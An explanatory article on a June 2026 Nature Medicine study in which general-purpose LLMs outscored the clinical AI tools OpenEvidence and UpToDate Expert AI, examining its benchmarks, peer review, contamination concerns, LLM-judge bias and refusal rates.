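# The Nature Medicine study that found general chatbots ahead of specialised medical AI tools

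## What did the study compare, and when?

In June 2026 *Nature Medicine* published a study in which three general-purpose AI models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, scored higher than two AI products made for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general-purpose models did better on exam questions, a public collection of health conversations, and questions that hospital clinicians had asked during their work.

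The paper's title is *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. Its first author is Krithik Vishwanath, of NYU Langone Health in New York and the University of Texas at Austin, and Eric Oermann of NYU Langone's neurosurgery department is a senior author. Most of their co-authors also work at NYU Langone, hence the short name "the NYU study". They did the study to address a gap in the evidence. In an early version of the paper, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) noted that OpenEvidence had so far received only in-house or qualitative evaluations, and that nobody independent had evaluated UpToDate Expert AI quantitatively.

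A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers questions in ordinary language. GPT (made by OpenAI), Gemini (Google) and Claude (Anthropic) are general models, meaning leading LLMs that their makers build for all purposes, from discussing a rash to correcting a computer program. The NYU study calls them frontier LLMs. A clinical tool is a product that runs on an LLM and that a company sells or offers to health professionals. Clinical tools commonly use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they first look up documents and then write an answer from them. The NYU study tested whether a system that works from medical journals beats a general model, as seems natural to expect.

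### The two clinical tools

OpenEvidence is a company whose search engine, also called OpenEvidence, answers clinicians' typed questions in writing, with references. Daniel Nadler founded the company in 2022, according to Mint's *What is OpenEvidence, the ‘ChatGPT for doctors’*, and the product is free for clinicians in the United States and Canada because advertisers pay for it. When OpenEvidence announced a funding round in January 2026, it said its annual revenue had reached $100 million. Realtid's *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA*, a Swedish report drawing on the Financial Times, put expected advertising income for 2026 at $400 million to $500 million. Investors valued the company at $12 billion in January and $15 billion in September.

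OpenEvidence says its content partners include the American College of Cardiology, the New England Journal of Medicine, the American Medical Association and the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, which writes widely used cancer guidelines.

Nearly every figure for how many doctors use OpenEvidence comes from the company itself. In January 2026 it claimed that more than 40% of US physicians used it on an average day. By October its website claimed 65% of US physicians but no longer specified daily use, and the company counted more than 42 million queries for September. Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026), a Brazilian report that repeated both numbers, cautioned that the 65% was not independently measured and that a query is a question typed into the system, not necessarily a separate patient. The best count so far comes from a JAMA paper by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and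 Women's Hospital. They found 703,265 clinicians, including nurse practitioners and physician assistants, active on the platform in June 2026, up from 355 in January 2024. According to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*, OpenEvidence supplied the data and employs three of the co-authors, although it did not fund the work.

Whereas OpenEvidence searches journals and guidelines, UpToDate Expert AI works from one publisher's digest of them. That digest, UpToDate, is a long-established medical reference work, written and peer-reviewed by specialists and used by thousands of hospitals. Its publisher, the information and software company Wolters Kluwer, launched the AI version on 24 September 2025 and opened it to selected hospital customers in the last quarter of that year. Wolters Kluwer (2025) said at the launch that the product answers questions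 only from the company's own evidence-based content, and that users can open the source passage, the assumptions behind the answer and the reasoning that led to it. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of the company's health division, told Fierce Healthcare, in *Wolters Kluwer jumps into the AI market*, that the restriction was meant to keep internet information out of the responses.

UpToDate Expert AI makes its money from subscriptions, mostly sold to hospitals but also to individual clinicians. About 250,000 active users had access at the start of the rollout. Wolters Kluwer (2026) reported that by August 2026 about 2,500 US hospitals and health systems had adopted it, more than 90% of the company's US institutional customers. This is again a company figure, and it counts the institutions that have chosen the product, not how often their doctors use it.

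An early version of the NYU paper repeated two usage claims of this kind. A peer reviewer objected that numbers from press material "should not be treated as epidemiologic facts," and the authors removed both claims. The exchange is in the *Peer Review File* (2026), which the journal released with the paper and which contains the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies.

Neither company has published its product's architecture, base model (the underlying LLM) or training method, as the NYU authors complained and TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reported. OpenEvidence describes its product as a set of proprietary models, each for one clinical sub-specialty, with a central "conductor" that routes every question to the most suitable one. It says it trains only on medical journals and medical data. Outside researchers tend to describe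 the product by its lookup step. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026), for example, calls it a retrieval-augmented clinical tool. Both descriptions can be true, but without the details, nobody outside the company can tell how much of an answer comes from the model's training and how much from the documents it has just looked up.

### A comparison of products

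The study compared general chatbots with specialised medical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which are also LLM products. It did not compare chatbots with more traditional medical software, although the headlines might suggest it did.

The early version's title compared "Generalist Large Language Models" with "Clinical Tools". One reviewer warned in the *Peer Review File* that readers might think the clinical tools were not LLMs. The same reviewer disliked "generalist" because OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are also generalists within medicine. The authors changed both terms, and the published title uses "General-Purpose" and "Specialized Clinical AI Tools" instead.

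Some press coverage introduced errors. Dennstädt's report *Medicine*, for the German technology site heise online, appeared under a headline about "specialized small language models". The study gives no basis for "small", since the makers of the clinical tools don't disclose the size of the models inside them. Other headlines named ChatGPT as the winner, but the NYU team did not test ChatGPT, which is OpenAI's consumer app. They sent their questions to the model GPT-5.2 through an API, a connection that lets software query a model directly.

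The researchers also used an API to reach Gemini and Claude. The clinical tools had no public API, so the researchers entered every question by hand on the ordinary web page. This made the test conditions somewhat unequal. Through the API, the NYU team could set the general models to vary their answers as little as possible. On the web pages, the researchers could neither see nor change the makers' hidden instructions, formatting and length limits. They acknowledged this as a limitation, but argued that doctors also have to use the clinical tools through the web page.

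The researchers turned on search tools for the general models in every run, so GPT, Gemini and Claude could look things up too. The study therefore compared whole systems, each made up of a model, search, instructions and presentation, rather than LLMs with and without search.

### The three tests

The researchers drew 500 multiple-choice questions at random from MedQA, a public set in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and counted how many each system answered correctly. They also drew 500 single-reply prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's public set of health conversations, and had a panel of three LLMs grade the replies against checklists written by doctors. They built a private set, Real Clinical Queries (RCQ), from 100 questions that clinicians had typed into NYU Langone's internal GPT system during routine care. Twelve US physicians rated the answers to these questions without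 knowing which system had written each one.

RCQ included a sixth system, Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary that appears at the top of many Google searches. Nobody markets it as a medical product. The study included it as a "real-world control" because any clinician who types a question into Google will see it, free of charge and without asking for it. A tool built for clinical decisions should do better than the Overview, and this comparison tests whether it does. The study did not test the Overview on MedQA or HealthBench.

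### Dates and versions

The work took about nine months, during which the general models changed and the study grew. The researchers put the MedQA and HealthBench questions to OpenEvidence in September 2025 and to UpToDate Expert AI in November, within weeks of its release. *Generalist Versus Specialist*, a news article in the Journal of Medical Internet Research (Spichak, 2026), reports that they submitted the paper to *Nature Medicine* on 1 December 2025. A preprint (a version released before peer review) came out the same month. At that stage the general models were GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and MedQA and HealthBench were the only tests.

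The team added RCQ in response to peer review. One reviewer objected that the two existing tests were public, so the general models might have been trained on the questions, and that no physician had judged any of the answers blind. The editor made addressing both points a particularly important condition for a revision. In February 2026 the team ran all three tests on newer general models, but returned to the clinical tools only for RCQ.

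| System | Preprint, December 2025 | Published study: MedQA and HealthBench | Published study: RCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-5 (version of August 2025) | GPT-5.2, February 2026 | GPT-5.2, February 2026 |
| Gemini | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, November 2025 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, February 2026 |
| Claude | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (version of September 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
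| OpenEvidence | September 2025 | September 2025 | February 2026 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | November 2025 | November 2025 | February 2026 |

The dates in the middle column do not match. On MedQA and HealthBench, the published paper compares general models from February 2026 with answers that the clinical tools gave three to five months earlier, a long time in this field. The Claude model also changed from Sonnet, Anthropic's middle range, to Opus, then its top range. When a reviewer asked about the version changes, the authors replied that they had used the most up-to-date general models when possible. They did not explain why they kept the older answers from the clinical tools, though a likely reason is the work of entering a thousand questions by hand twice.

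The age difference between the systems probably doesn't overturn the result, because the general models already scored higher in the preprint, where the systems were much closer in age. But the size of the gap on those two tests reflects an uneven comparison. RCQ was the only test on which the general models and the clinical tools all answered in the same month.

*Nature Medicine* published the study on 12 June 2026. About two weeks later, a preprint by Feng and colleagues reported the opposite result, with doctors preferring OpenEvidence to three general models. In September, *Nature Medicine* published a letter questioning how broadly the NYU study's conclusions apply. On 2 November, in The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world*, the oncologist Ido Wolf still introduced the study as a new article. On 11 November, Avvenire's column *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026) misattributed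 it to *Nature*, a different journal.

By then all three general models were out of date. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* reports that in September OpenEvidence was already comparing its systems with newer models from the same three makers: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

The clinical tools have also changed, though less visibly because their names stay the same. In September 2026, OpenEvidence announced a new default model, Osler, and two slower ones, Sackett and Snow, that search more extensively before answering. TechTarget reported that a fourth, Darwin, is open only to selected institutions and researchers. Wolters Kluwer added drug-dosing guidance to UpToDate Expert AI in August, six months after the NYU team last queried it.

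## What did the exam questions and HealthBench show?

The general models scored higher on both public tests, but by very different margins. On MedQA, which has an answer key, they led OpenEvidence by between three and 39 questions out of 500. On HealthBench they averaged about 19 points more than the clinical tools, though HealthBench scores depend heavily on the grader.

### MedQA

A typical MedQA question describes a patient in a paragraph, asks for the diagnosis or the next step, and offers four answers, one of them correct. A system's accuracy is the share of questions on which its answer matches the key. Grading takes some care because LLMs don't always reply with just a letter. In *Medmarks*, an open collection of 30 medical benchmarks, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) found that automatic grading sometimes marked correct answers wrong because of their format. The NYU team used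 GPT-4.1 to extract the final answer from each reply, ran a text-matching program alongside it, and checked by hand wherever the two disagreed.

| System and date of answers | Correct out of 500 | Accuracy | 95% interval | Correct in the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 487 | 97.4% | 95.6–98.5% | 473 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| GPT-5.2, February 2026 | 471 | 94.2% | 91.8–95.9% | 481 (GPT-5) |
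| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 451 | 90.2% | 87.3–92.5% | 457 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| OpenEvidence, September 2025 | 448 | 89.6% | 86.6–92.0% | 448 |
| UpToDate Expert AI, November 2025 | 442 | 88.4% | 85.3–90.9% | 442 |

The intervals show roughly how much each accuracy might change with a different random sample of 500 questions. They come from applying the Wilson formula, a standard method, to the counts of correct answers. The same formula reproduces the intervals Vishwanath and colleagues gave for the clinical tools in the preprint.

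All five systems did well by human standards. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, put the passing score on MedQA at 60% and the human-expert score at 87%. At scores this high, the ranking depends on a small number of questions. OpenEvidence got 52 wrong, Claude 49 and Gemini 13.

The authors used McNemar's test to check whether such differences could be luck. It compares systems that answered the same questions, as these did. Suppose two students sit the same 100-question exam, and Ann scores 91 and Ben 85. The test ignores the questions they both got right or both got wrong, because those don't show who is better, and uses only the ones where one was right and the other wrong. If Ann and Ben were equally good, each of these would be like a coin toss. Suppose Ann got 11 of them right and Ben 5. A fair coin gives a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about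 21% of the time, so Ann's lead may well be luck. If Ann instead got 6 right and Ben none, which is possible with the same exam scores, the probability would be only 3%.

Claude beat OpenEvidence by three questions and UpToDate Expert AI by nine, but the paper reports no significant lead over either tool. A lead of three cannot be statistically significant, because even the most favourable split, with three questions that only Claude got right and none that only OpenEvidence got right, has a probability of 25%. Gemini's lead of 39 over OpenEvidence is far too large to be due to chance. GPT's lead of 23 probably is too, since in the preprint a lead of 25 (Gemini 3 Pro over OpenEvidence) had a probability of 0.3% after correction for multiple comparisons. On MedQA, then, the claim in the paper's title holds for two of the three general models.

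The preprint also reported average accuracy by group, with 94.1% for the general models and 89.0% for the clinical tools. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A reviewer objected that comparing three systems with two was not enough to draw conclusions about whole categories. The authors agreed and removed every grouped analysis, so the published claims are about individual products.

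MedQA also has a more basic weakness as a guide to practice, because doctors don't supply four possible answers with their questions. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the choices from twelve LLMs, on MedQA and two similar question sets, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Accuracy fell most for the two models with special medical training. None of the five systems in the NYU study was among the twelve, but the size of the drop suggests that a score in the nineties is much weaker evidence of ability on open questions than it seems.

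### How HealthBench turns a reply into a score

HealthBench consists of 5,000 health conversations, each with its own checklist instead of an answer key. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper on a similar Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote the checklists, which contain 48,562 criteria in total and typically 11 per conversation.

Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. Positive criteria describe things a good reply should do, and negative ones describe faults. A judge decides whether the reply meets each criterion, yes or no, with no partial credit. The score is then:

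(points of all criteria the reply meets) ÷ (sum of all positive points on the checklist)

In an invented example, a user writes that one arm has suddenly gone weak and asks whether to lie down for a while. The checklist gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance at once, 5 for naming stroke as a possible cause, and 5 for asking the user to note when the weakness began, for a maximum of 20. It deducts 8 for recommending aspirin, which can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding. A reply that tells the user to call an ambulance at once and names stroke as a possible cause earns 15 points, or 75%. If the same reply also recommends aspirin, it earns 15 − 8 = 7 points, or 35%.

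A bad enough reply gets a negative score. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, count that score as zero, while *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes a version of the scoring that keeps it negative. That version gives every conversation equal weight in the final average, however long its checklist.

This way of scoring tends to favour thorough replies, because each additional relevant point may raise the score, while length lowers it only if the checklist includes a penalty for it.

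In the published study, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each graded the replies, and the majority decided. GPT-5.2 scored 88.0, the other two general models 79.3 and 77.0, and the two clinical tools 62.6 and 61.3. Unlike on MedQA, the gap between the lowest general model and the higher clinical tool was wide, at more than 14 points.

HealthBench sorts its conversations into seven themes: emergency referrals, asking for missing context, global health, health data tasks, communication suited to the user's expertise, responding under uncertainty, and depth of response. In the preprint, GPT-5 came first or tied for first in all seven, with perfect scores in four. OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI came last or tied for last in every theme. The grouped comparison, which the authors later dropped, found significant gaps in emergency referrals and communication suited to the user's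 expertise.

The benchmark also labels each criterion by the quality it measures: accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context, or following instructions. The preprint's grouped comparison favoured the general models on completeness, communication and context, but listed no significant advantage on accuracy. With so few systems per group, this is weak evidence that the groups were equally accurate, but it suggests that much of the HealthBench gap came from what the clinical tools left out and how they communicated, not mainly from false statements.

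### Same answers, lower scores

In the preprint, GPT-4.1 graded everything. A reviewer objected to having one OpenAI model as the only judge of an OpenAI benchmark, and the scores fell sharply after the authors replaced GPT-4.1 with the panel.

| HealthBench score, higher score first in each pair | Preprint, one judge (GPT-4.1) | Published study, panel of three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 97.0 (GPT-5) | 88.0 (GPT-5.2) |
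| The other two general models | 90.5 and 87.7 | 79.3 and 77.0 |
| The two clinical tools | 75.2 and 74.3 | 62.6 and 61.3 |
| Average lead of the general models | 17.0 | 19.5 |

In the preprint, Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.7. UpToDate Expert AI scored slightly higher than OpenEvidence, but the difference could be due to chance.

The clinical tools' scores show the effect of changing the judges more clearly than the general models' scores do. The general models changed between the two versions of the paper, so their drop mixes the effect of new judges with the effect of new models. The researchers didn't rerun the clinical tools on HealthBench, so the panel graded the same replies that GPT-4.1 had graded, and gave them about 13 points less. The *Peer Review File* describes no other change in grading. A HealthBench score of 62 therefore means that these three judges,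 using these checklists, awarded 62% of the available points, not that a tool gets 62% of medicine right. A different judge would have awarded considerably more points for the same replies.

The general chatbots stayed ahead of the specialised tools when the panel replaced GPT-4.1 as grader, and the average gap grew by 2.5 points. The panel was stricter, and two of its three members came from companies other than OpenAI, which makes it less likely that GPT-4.1's grading created the gap.

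Comparing these numbers with HealthBench scores published elsewhere is risky for another reason. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 a score of 63.3% on the full benchmark, 42.0% on HealthBench Hard (a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations) and 94.5% on HealthBench Consensus (a subset focused on criteria several physicians had agreed on). The NYU team told their reviewers that they had sampled from the full benchmark, but their score of 88.0 is much closer to OpenAI's figure for Consensus. Leaving out multi-turn conversations, turning on search and using other judges may account for part of this. The preprint's phrase "mean consensus scores" may also mean that the team graded replies only on the consensus criteria. If so, the test was easier than the full HealthBench for every system, which would affect the scores more than the ranking.

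OpenAI's validation found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another when judging replies. An LLM judge is therefore no worse than a physician by this measure, but physicians are themselves an imprecise standard. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a reply met a criterion. Physicians grading the same case disagreed in 22.5% of cases, mostly over borderline replies. Random disagreement largely averages out over 500 conversations, so it can't easily produce a gap of 19 points, but a shared preference for one kind of answer would not average out.

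### Old answers against newer models

The clinical tools answered both tests three to five months before the general models did, but the extra months don't seem to explain the general models' lead on MedQA. The preprint allows a rough check, because it tested older general models that were much closer in age to the clinical tools. The three older models together answered 1,411 of 1,500 MedQA questions correctly, and the three newer ones answered 1,409. Gemini improved by 14 questions, but GPT lost 10 and Claude lost 6, even though the new Claude came from a higher product range. Claude's lead over OpenEvidence therefore fell from nine questions to three.

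The check is less reliable for HealthBench because the judges changed too, but the general models still led by 17 points when the systems were of similar age.

There are no February results for the clinical tools, a gap that matters most for UpToDate Expert AI because a newly launched product can improve quickly.

### Had the models seen the questions before?

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, is the most obvious worry about any public test. One reviewer considered it "especially problematic" here because the general models train on huge amounts of web text. OpenEvidence made the same point first in its public criticism on LinkedIn, which Kucharski quotes in *Benchmark bickering*. The company wrote that other LLMs had already seen common benchmark questions and their answers.

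The study did not test MedQA or HealthBench for contamination. It cites instead the results on RCQ, whose questions had never been public and on which the general models also scored higher than the clinical tools. This is strong evidence against the suggestion that the general models lead only because they memorised the tests, but it does not show how many points memorisation added on MedQA.

Nananukul and Kejriwal's experiment allows a rough estimate of how many of the questions LLMs were trained on. In September 2026 they showed LLMs only the four answer choices of a question and asked them to reconstruct the question. A model that can reconstruct a specific patient's case from four short phrases was probably trained on it. The two best models did this for about a quarter of the questions, and the weakest for 9%. Models were also more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct, by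 7.4 points on average. But for every model, the largest group was questions it answered correctly and could not reconstruct.

If a quarter of MedQA is familiar to a model, and familiarity raises its accuracy on those questions by 7.4 points, the gain on the whole test is a little under 2 points, or about nine questions in 500. Gemini's lead of 39 questions over OpenEvidence and GPT's lead of 23 are much larger than that, but Claude's lead of three is smaller. The estimate is based on different models and could be off in either direction. It could be too low because a model may remember an answer without being able to reconstruct the question. It could also be too high, since easy questions are probably easier both to answer and to reconstruct, in which case some of the 7.4 points don't come from memory.

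The calculation also assumes that the clinical tools had no such help. This favours them, because the undisclosed LLMs inside both products may have seen the questions too. OpenEvidence describes training only on medical material, but that can include exam questions with explanations.

A reviewer objected that tests of this kind partly measure how new a model is, because newer models have had more opportunity to be trained on the benchmarks. The authors accepted that the general models benefit from faster updates. But the MedQA totals give the objection little support, because three newer models together did no better than the three they replaced.

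### OpenAI's benchmark, and judges from among the contestants

OpenAI wrote HealthBench, and OpenAI's model came first on it. One reviewer thought the company had very likely used inside knowledge of the benchmark while developing later GPT models. The authors conceded the risk and, after the second round of review, expanded their statement of it to include possible similarities in training data, training goals and checklist design.

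GPT-5.2 also ranked first in a separate evaluation by Warner and colleagues, whose collection of open-ended medical tasks includes HealthBench and tests from other makers. But GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, was one of the judges for nearly all of those tasks, so the objection still partly applies.

The objection mainly concerns GPT's first place. Google and Anthropic did not write HealthBench, and their models also scored far above both clinical tools. They could have trained their models towards the public checklists, but so could OpenEvidence and Wolters Kluwer.

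The choice of judges is a harder problem. The preprint's only judge, GPT-4.1, came from the same company as one of the models tested but was not itself tested. In the published study, the three general models being tested were also the judges, and neither clinical tool was a judge. Majority voting protects against a judge that scores its own replies too highly, because the other two can outvote it. But if all three give higher scores to the same kind of reply, such as a long, well-organised one that covers every contingency, voting won't correct the bias. All three general models would then have an advantage over products that write differently.

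The NYU team acknowledged that this bias was possible and that the panel reduced it without removing it. The same reviewer called the panel "a reasonable fix" but insisted that some circularity remained. Physicians would have to grade the same HealthBench replies to settle the matter, and the NYU team did not arrange this. An experiment within the Real-POCQi study compares LLM judges with doctors on other questions.

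### Points for style

OpenEvidence also complained that HealthBench rewards arbitrary style choices. As an example, the company said one of its answers scored 20% worse for lacking a specific email header.

The scoring rule makes such a loss quite possible. A criterion worth 5 points on a checklist with a maximum of 25 accounts for a fifth of the score, whatever its medical importance. Whether the criterion is arbitrary depends on what the user wanted. If somebody asks for an email to send to a patient, the header is part of the task, and HealthBench checks whether replies follow instructions. But a clinician choosing a reference tool is unlikely to care much about email headers.

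A case reproduced by Ravichandran and colleagues, who work for the maker of a competing clinical tool, shows how hard it can be to separate style from safety. A user, evidently a professional, describes a haemophilia patient with a joint bleed and falling blood pressure. Under the checklist, a reply earns 10 points for telling the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences, and loses 10 for failing to direct the user to call emergency help. It also earns 7 points for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving specific doses of the clotting factor. The company's tool recommended fluids and the clotting factor, without a dose, and did not say to call for help. It earned 7 points and lost 10. Leaving out the call for help made a difference of 20 points on a checklist with a maximum of 25. That advice is sound, and a frightened relative would need to hear it first, but it may be the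 least useful line in the reply for a doctor already in an emergency department.

Warner and colleagues note that HealthBench consists mostly of conversations with patients, while the clinical tools serve professionals. A reviewer of the NYU paper asked whether it was fair to mark such tools down for communication if the benchmark assessed communication with lay people. The authors agreed that the intended audience should count and answered with the RCQ test, in which the physicians rated how clear the answers were for clinicians. The reviewers also suggested matching the length or format of the replies, but the authors declined because both are part of what each product gives its users. Oermann replied to OpenEvidence's public attack only in general terms, telling Spichak that the team stood by the study.

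The objection about style is a strong one against using HealthBench to rank tools for doctors. The benchmark was written largely for patients, which could explain a good part of the gap. One email header can't explain a gap spread over 500 conversations.

### OpenEvidence's perfect exam score

OpenEvidence, which now disputes these benchmarks, had itself advertised an exam result. In August 2025, it announced the first AI to score 100% on the US medical licensing exam, according to HIStalk's *Healthcare AI News 8/20/25* (2025). Its founder, Daniel Nadler, credited six months of work on the company's models, including a more advanced one for reasoning, in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model*.

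The test was an official sample exam, in a version that other researchers had published in 2023. OpenEvidence left out the questions with images and corrected one recording error in the published data. It also rejected the official answer to one question, about the antidepressant Wellbutrin, after seven independent psychiatrists had agreed with its own system's answer. The company disclosed these small adjustments, but without the last one the score would not have been perfect.

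In the preprint, Vishwanath and colleagues remarked that OpenEvidence had fallen short of its reported 100%. The comparison is loose because MedQA is a different set of questions from the exam behind that score. The company also said a new AI system took the exam, and that system may not have been the model behind the public search page in September.

The authors made better use of the claim during peer review. When a reviewer argued that tests like MedQA don't suit tools built for looking things up, the authors replied that some developers of clinical tools report results on such tests themselves, so they evidently consider them relevant. Kucharski makes a similar point by asking whether anyone would have dismissed the exam as unrepresentative if OpenEvidence had done badly on it. This is a good argument about consistency, and it also applies to contamination, because the sample exam had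 been public for years before OpenEvidence was tested on it. But it doesn't show that MedQA predicts how useful a tool is to a doctor.

### Why the authors call HealthBench supplementary

In the second round of review, one reviewer asked the authors to treat the physicians' ratings of the RCQ answers as the main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary. The authors agreed and said so in the paper, giving four reasons: OpenAI developed the benchmark, each checklist reflects the judgment of only a few physicians, the public documentation gives little detail about how OpenAI built it, and the models on the judging panel graded answers from competing models.

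## How did doctors rate the answers to real clinical questions?

Doctors also rated the general models higher. On RCQ, the set of questions from NYU Langone, the three general models averaged between 3.52 and 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 4. OpenEvidence averaged 3.24 and UpToDate Expert AI 3.17. The gap is modest, but this was the study's best test because the questions were unpublished and the doctors were blinded.

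### How peer review led to the test

Vishwanath and colleagues added RCQ after the two reviewers at *Nature Medicine* disagreed about the first version. One found the paper clear and thought the result important to publish, even though public benchmarks are limited. The other wrote that its problems "cannot be resolved through incremental revision alone". This reviewer objected that the team had used public questions and no blinded doctors, and had not looked for harmful recommendations, sorted the errors into types or checked whether the systems declined to answer when they should. In a letter included in the *Peer Review File*, the editor asked for uncontaminated questions, blinded clinicians and measures that fit the products' intended use.

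The authors built RCQ to meet all three of the editor's demands. They also narrowed their claims, deleting the preprint's suggestion that the distinction between clinical and general-purpose LLMs might become increasingly artificial. The revised paper says that the strengths of general models may outweigh medical tuning "for particular tasks". The revision satisfied the friendlier reviewer, but the critical one still wanted a proper analysis of errors and a comparison of cost, speed and citation quality.

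### How the test worked

The queries came from a version of GPT that NYU Langone runs in compliance with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The researchers removed identifying details from the 100 queries and put each one to all six systems, including Google's AI Overview. Three physicians, chosen at random from the twelve, rated each answer.

Each rater used a written guide to score answers from 1 to 4 on clinical correctness, completeness, safety and clarity for clinicians. A safety score of 1 meant that the answer was dangerous or missed critical warning signs, while a 4 meant that, without being prompted, it included warning signs, reasons not to use a treatment, and advice on when to escalate. Clarity scores ranged from confusing or disorganised to exceptionally clear and easy to skim. Raters had instructions to assume that the reader was a health professional unless the query asked for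 text for patients. They also recorded, yes or no, whether the answer contained harmful content and whether it contained a hallucination (something the system had made up).

Six systems each received 100 queries, and three physicians rated each response, giving 1,800 ratings, or about 150 per physician. In 32 cases a system declined to answer. The researchers dropped the 96 ratings of those refusals, which left 1,704 ratings of 568 answers.

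Some doctors rate more strictly than others, and a rater may see a bigger difference between scores of 2 and 3 than between 3 and 4. The team's main regression model adjusted for how strict each rater was and treated the scores as ordered, without assuming they were equally spaced.

The Sparse Thoughts blog post *what did they actually measure?* (2026) points out that the significance tests comparing the systems covered only the 74 questions that all six had answered, fewer than the headline number suggests. If any system refused a question, that question was excluded for all six systems.

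### The scores

The general models and the clinical tools all gave these answers in February 2026.

| System | Average score (1 to 4), without refusals | Refusals in 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1 to 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 1 to 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1 to 3 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 6 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 1 to 3 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 19 |

The systems fell into two tiers, with the three general models in the upper one. Every statistically significant difference was between a system in the upper tier and one in the lower. Differences within each tier could be due to chance, so the test doesn't show that Gemini is better than Claude or that OpenEvidence is better than UpToDate Expert AI.

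The general models outscored the clinical tools by between 0.28 points (Claude over OpenEvidence) and 0.45 points (Gemini over UpToDate Expert AI). If the doctors had given only 3s and 4s, an average of 3.62 would mean that 62% of the scores were 4s, and an average of 3.24 would mean that 24% were. The real scores included some 1s and 2s, but every system averaged above 3, and the NYU team counted 3 and 4 as acceptable. The doctors found most answers from every system acceptable and were more willing to give the general models top marks.

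Google's AI Overview scored slightly higher than both clinical tools, though not significantly. By these ratings, a doctor who typed the question into Google would have received an answer about as good as one from a product built for clinical decisions. The average may slightly overstate the Overview's quality, since raters complained of factual errors more often for it than for any other system in their written comments.

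The systems differed most in clarity and least in correctness. Sparse Thoughts quotes the paper's values for Kendall's W as about 0.29 for clarity and 0.14 for correctness. The statistic runs from 0, when the systems have no consistent order, to 1, when their order is always the same. OpenEvidence had the lowest clarity score, 2.84, and the authors concluded that its weakness "was communication, not knowledge".

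Poor clarity lowered OpenEvidence's score considerably, but it would probably have trailed the general models anyway. If the overall score is a plain average of the four qualities, OpenEvidence must have averaged about 3.37 on the other three. Had it also scored 3.37 for clarity, its overall average would have risen from 3.24 to 3.37, closing a little under half of its gap to Claude and a third of its gap to Gemini.

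### UpToDate's 19 refusals

UpToDate Expert AI declined nearly one question in five, significantly more than any other system except Google's Overview, which declined six. UpToDate's average of 3.17 covers only the 81 questions it answered, so it would overstate the tool's performance if the declined questions were the harder ones.

One way to count the refusals is to give each the lowest score:

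(81 × 3.17 + 19 × 1) ÷ 100 = 2.76

Under the same rule, Google's Overview would fall to 3.13, and the other four systems would each lose at most 0.08 points. UpToDate Expert AI would then be clearly last instead of roughly level with OpenEvidence.

Giving a refusal the lowest score on every quality is too harsh, because a refusal contains no dangerous advice. If each refusal got 4 for safety and 1 for each of the other three qualities, it would average 1.75, and UpToDate Expert AI would still be last, with a score of 2.90.

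A refusal may also be the right response. Wolters Kluwer designed the product to answer only from its own reference work, so when that work doesn't cover a question, the product can only decline or guess. A doctor who gets a refusal can look elsewhere after losing a few seconds, but may act on a confident wrong answer. Some of the queries may not have been reference questions, since clinicians had typed them into a general chatbot that also writes letters and handouts.

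The authors presented the refusal rate to the reviewers as a rough measure of how the systems handle uncertainty, but the rate doesn't distinguish sensible caution from failure. To do that, someone would have to check whether UpToDate contained the answers to the 19 questions. If it did, refusing nearly a fifth of the time is a serious fault in a reference tool, but if not, 3.17 is the fairer number.

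### Why the doctors disagreed about answers but agreed about systems

The raters often gave the same answer different scores. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Here it was between 0.10 and 0.20. The paper calls this "fair", but values so close to zero indicate little agreement beyond chance.

Yet the same doctors largely agreed about which systems were better. All twelve ranked the general models above the clinical tools, and Kendall's W for their rankings of the six systems was 0.651. If they had ranked the systems at random, the chance of agreement this strong would have been about one in four million.

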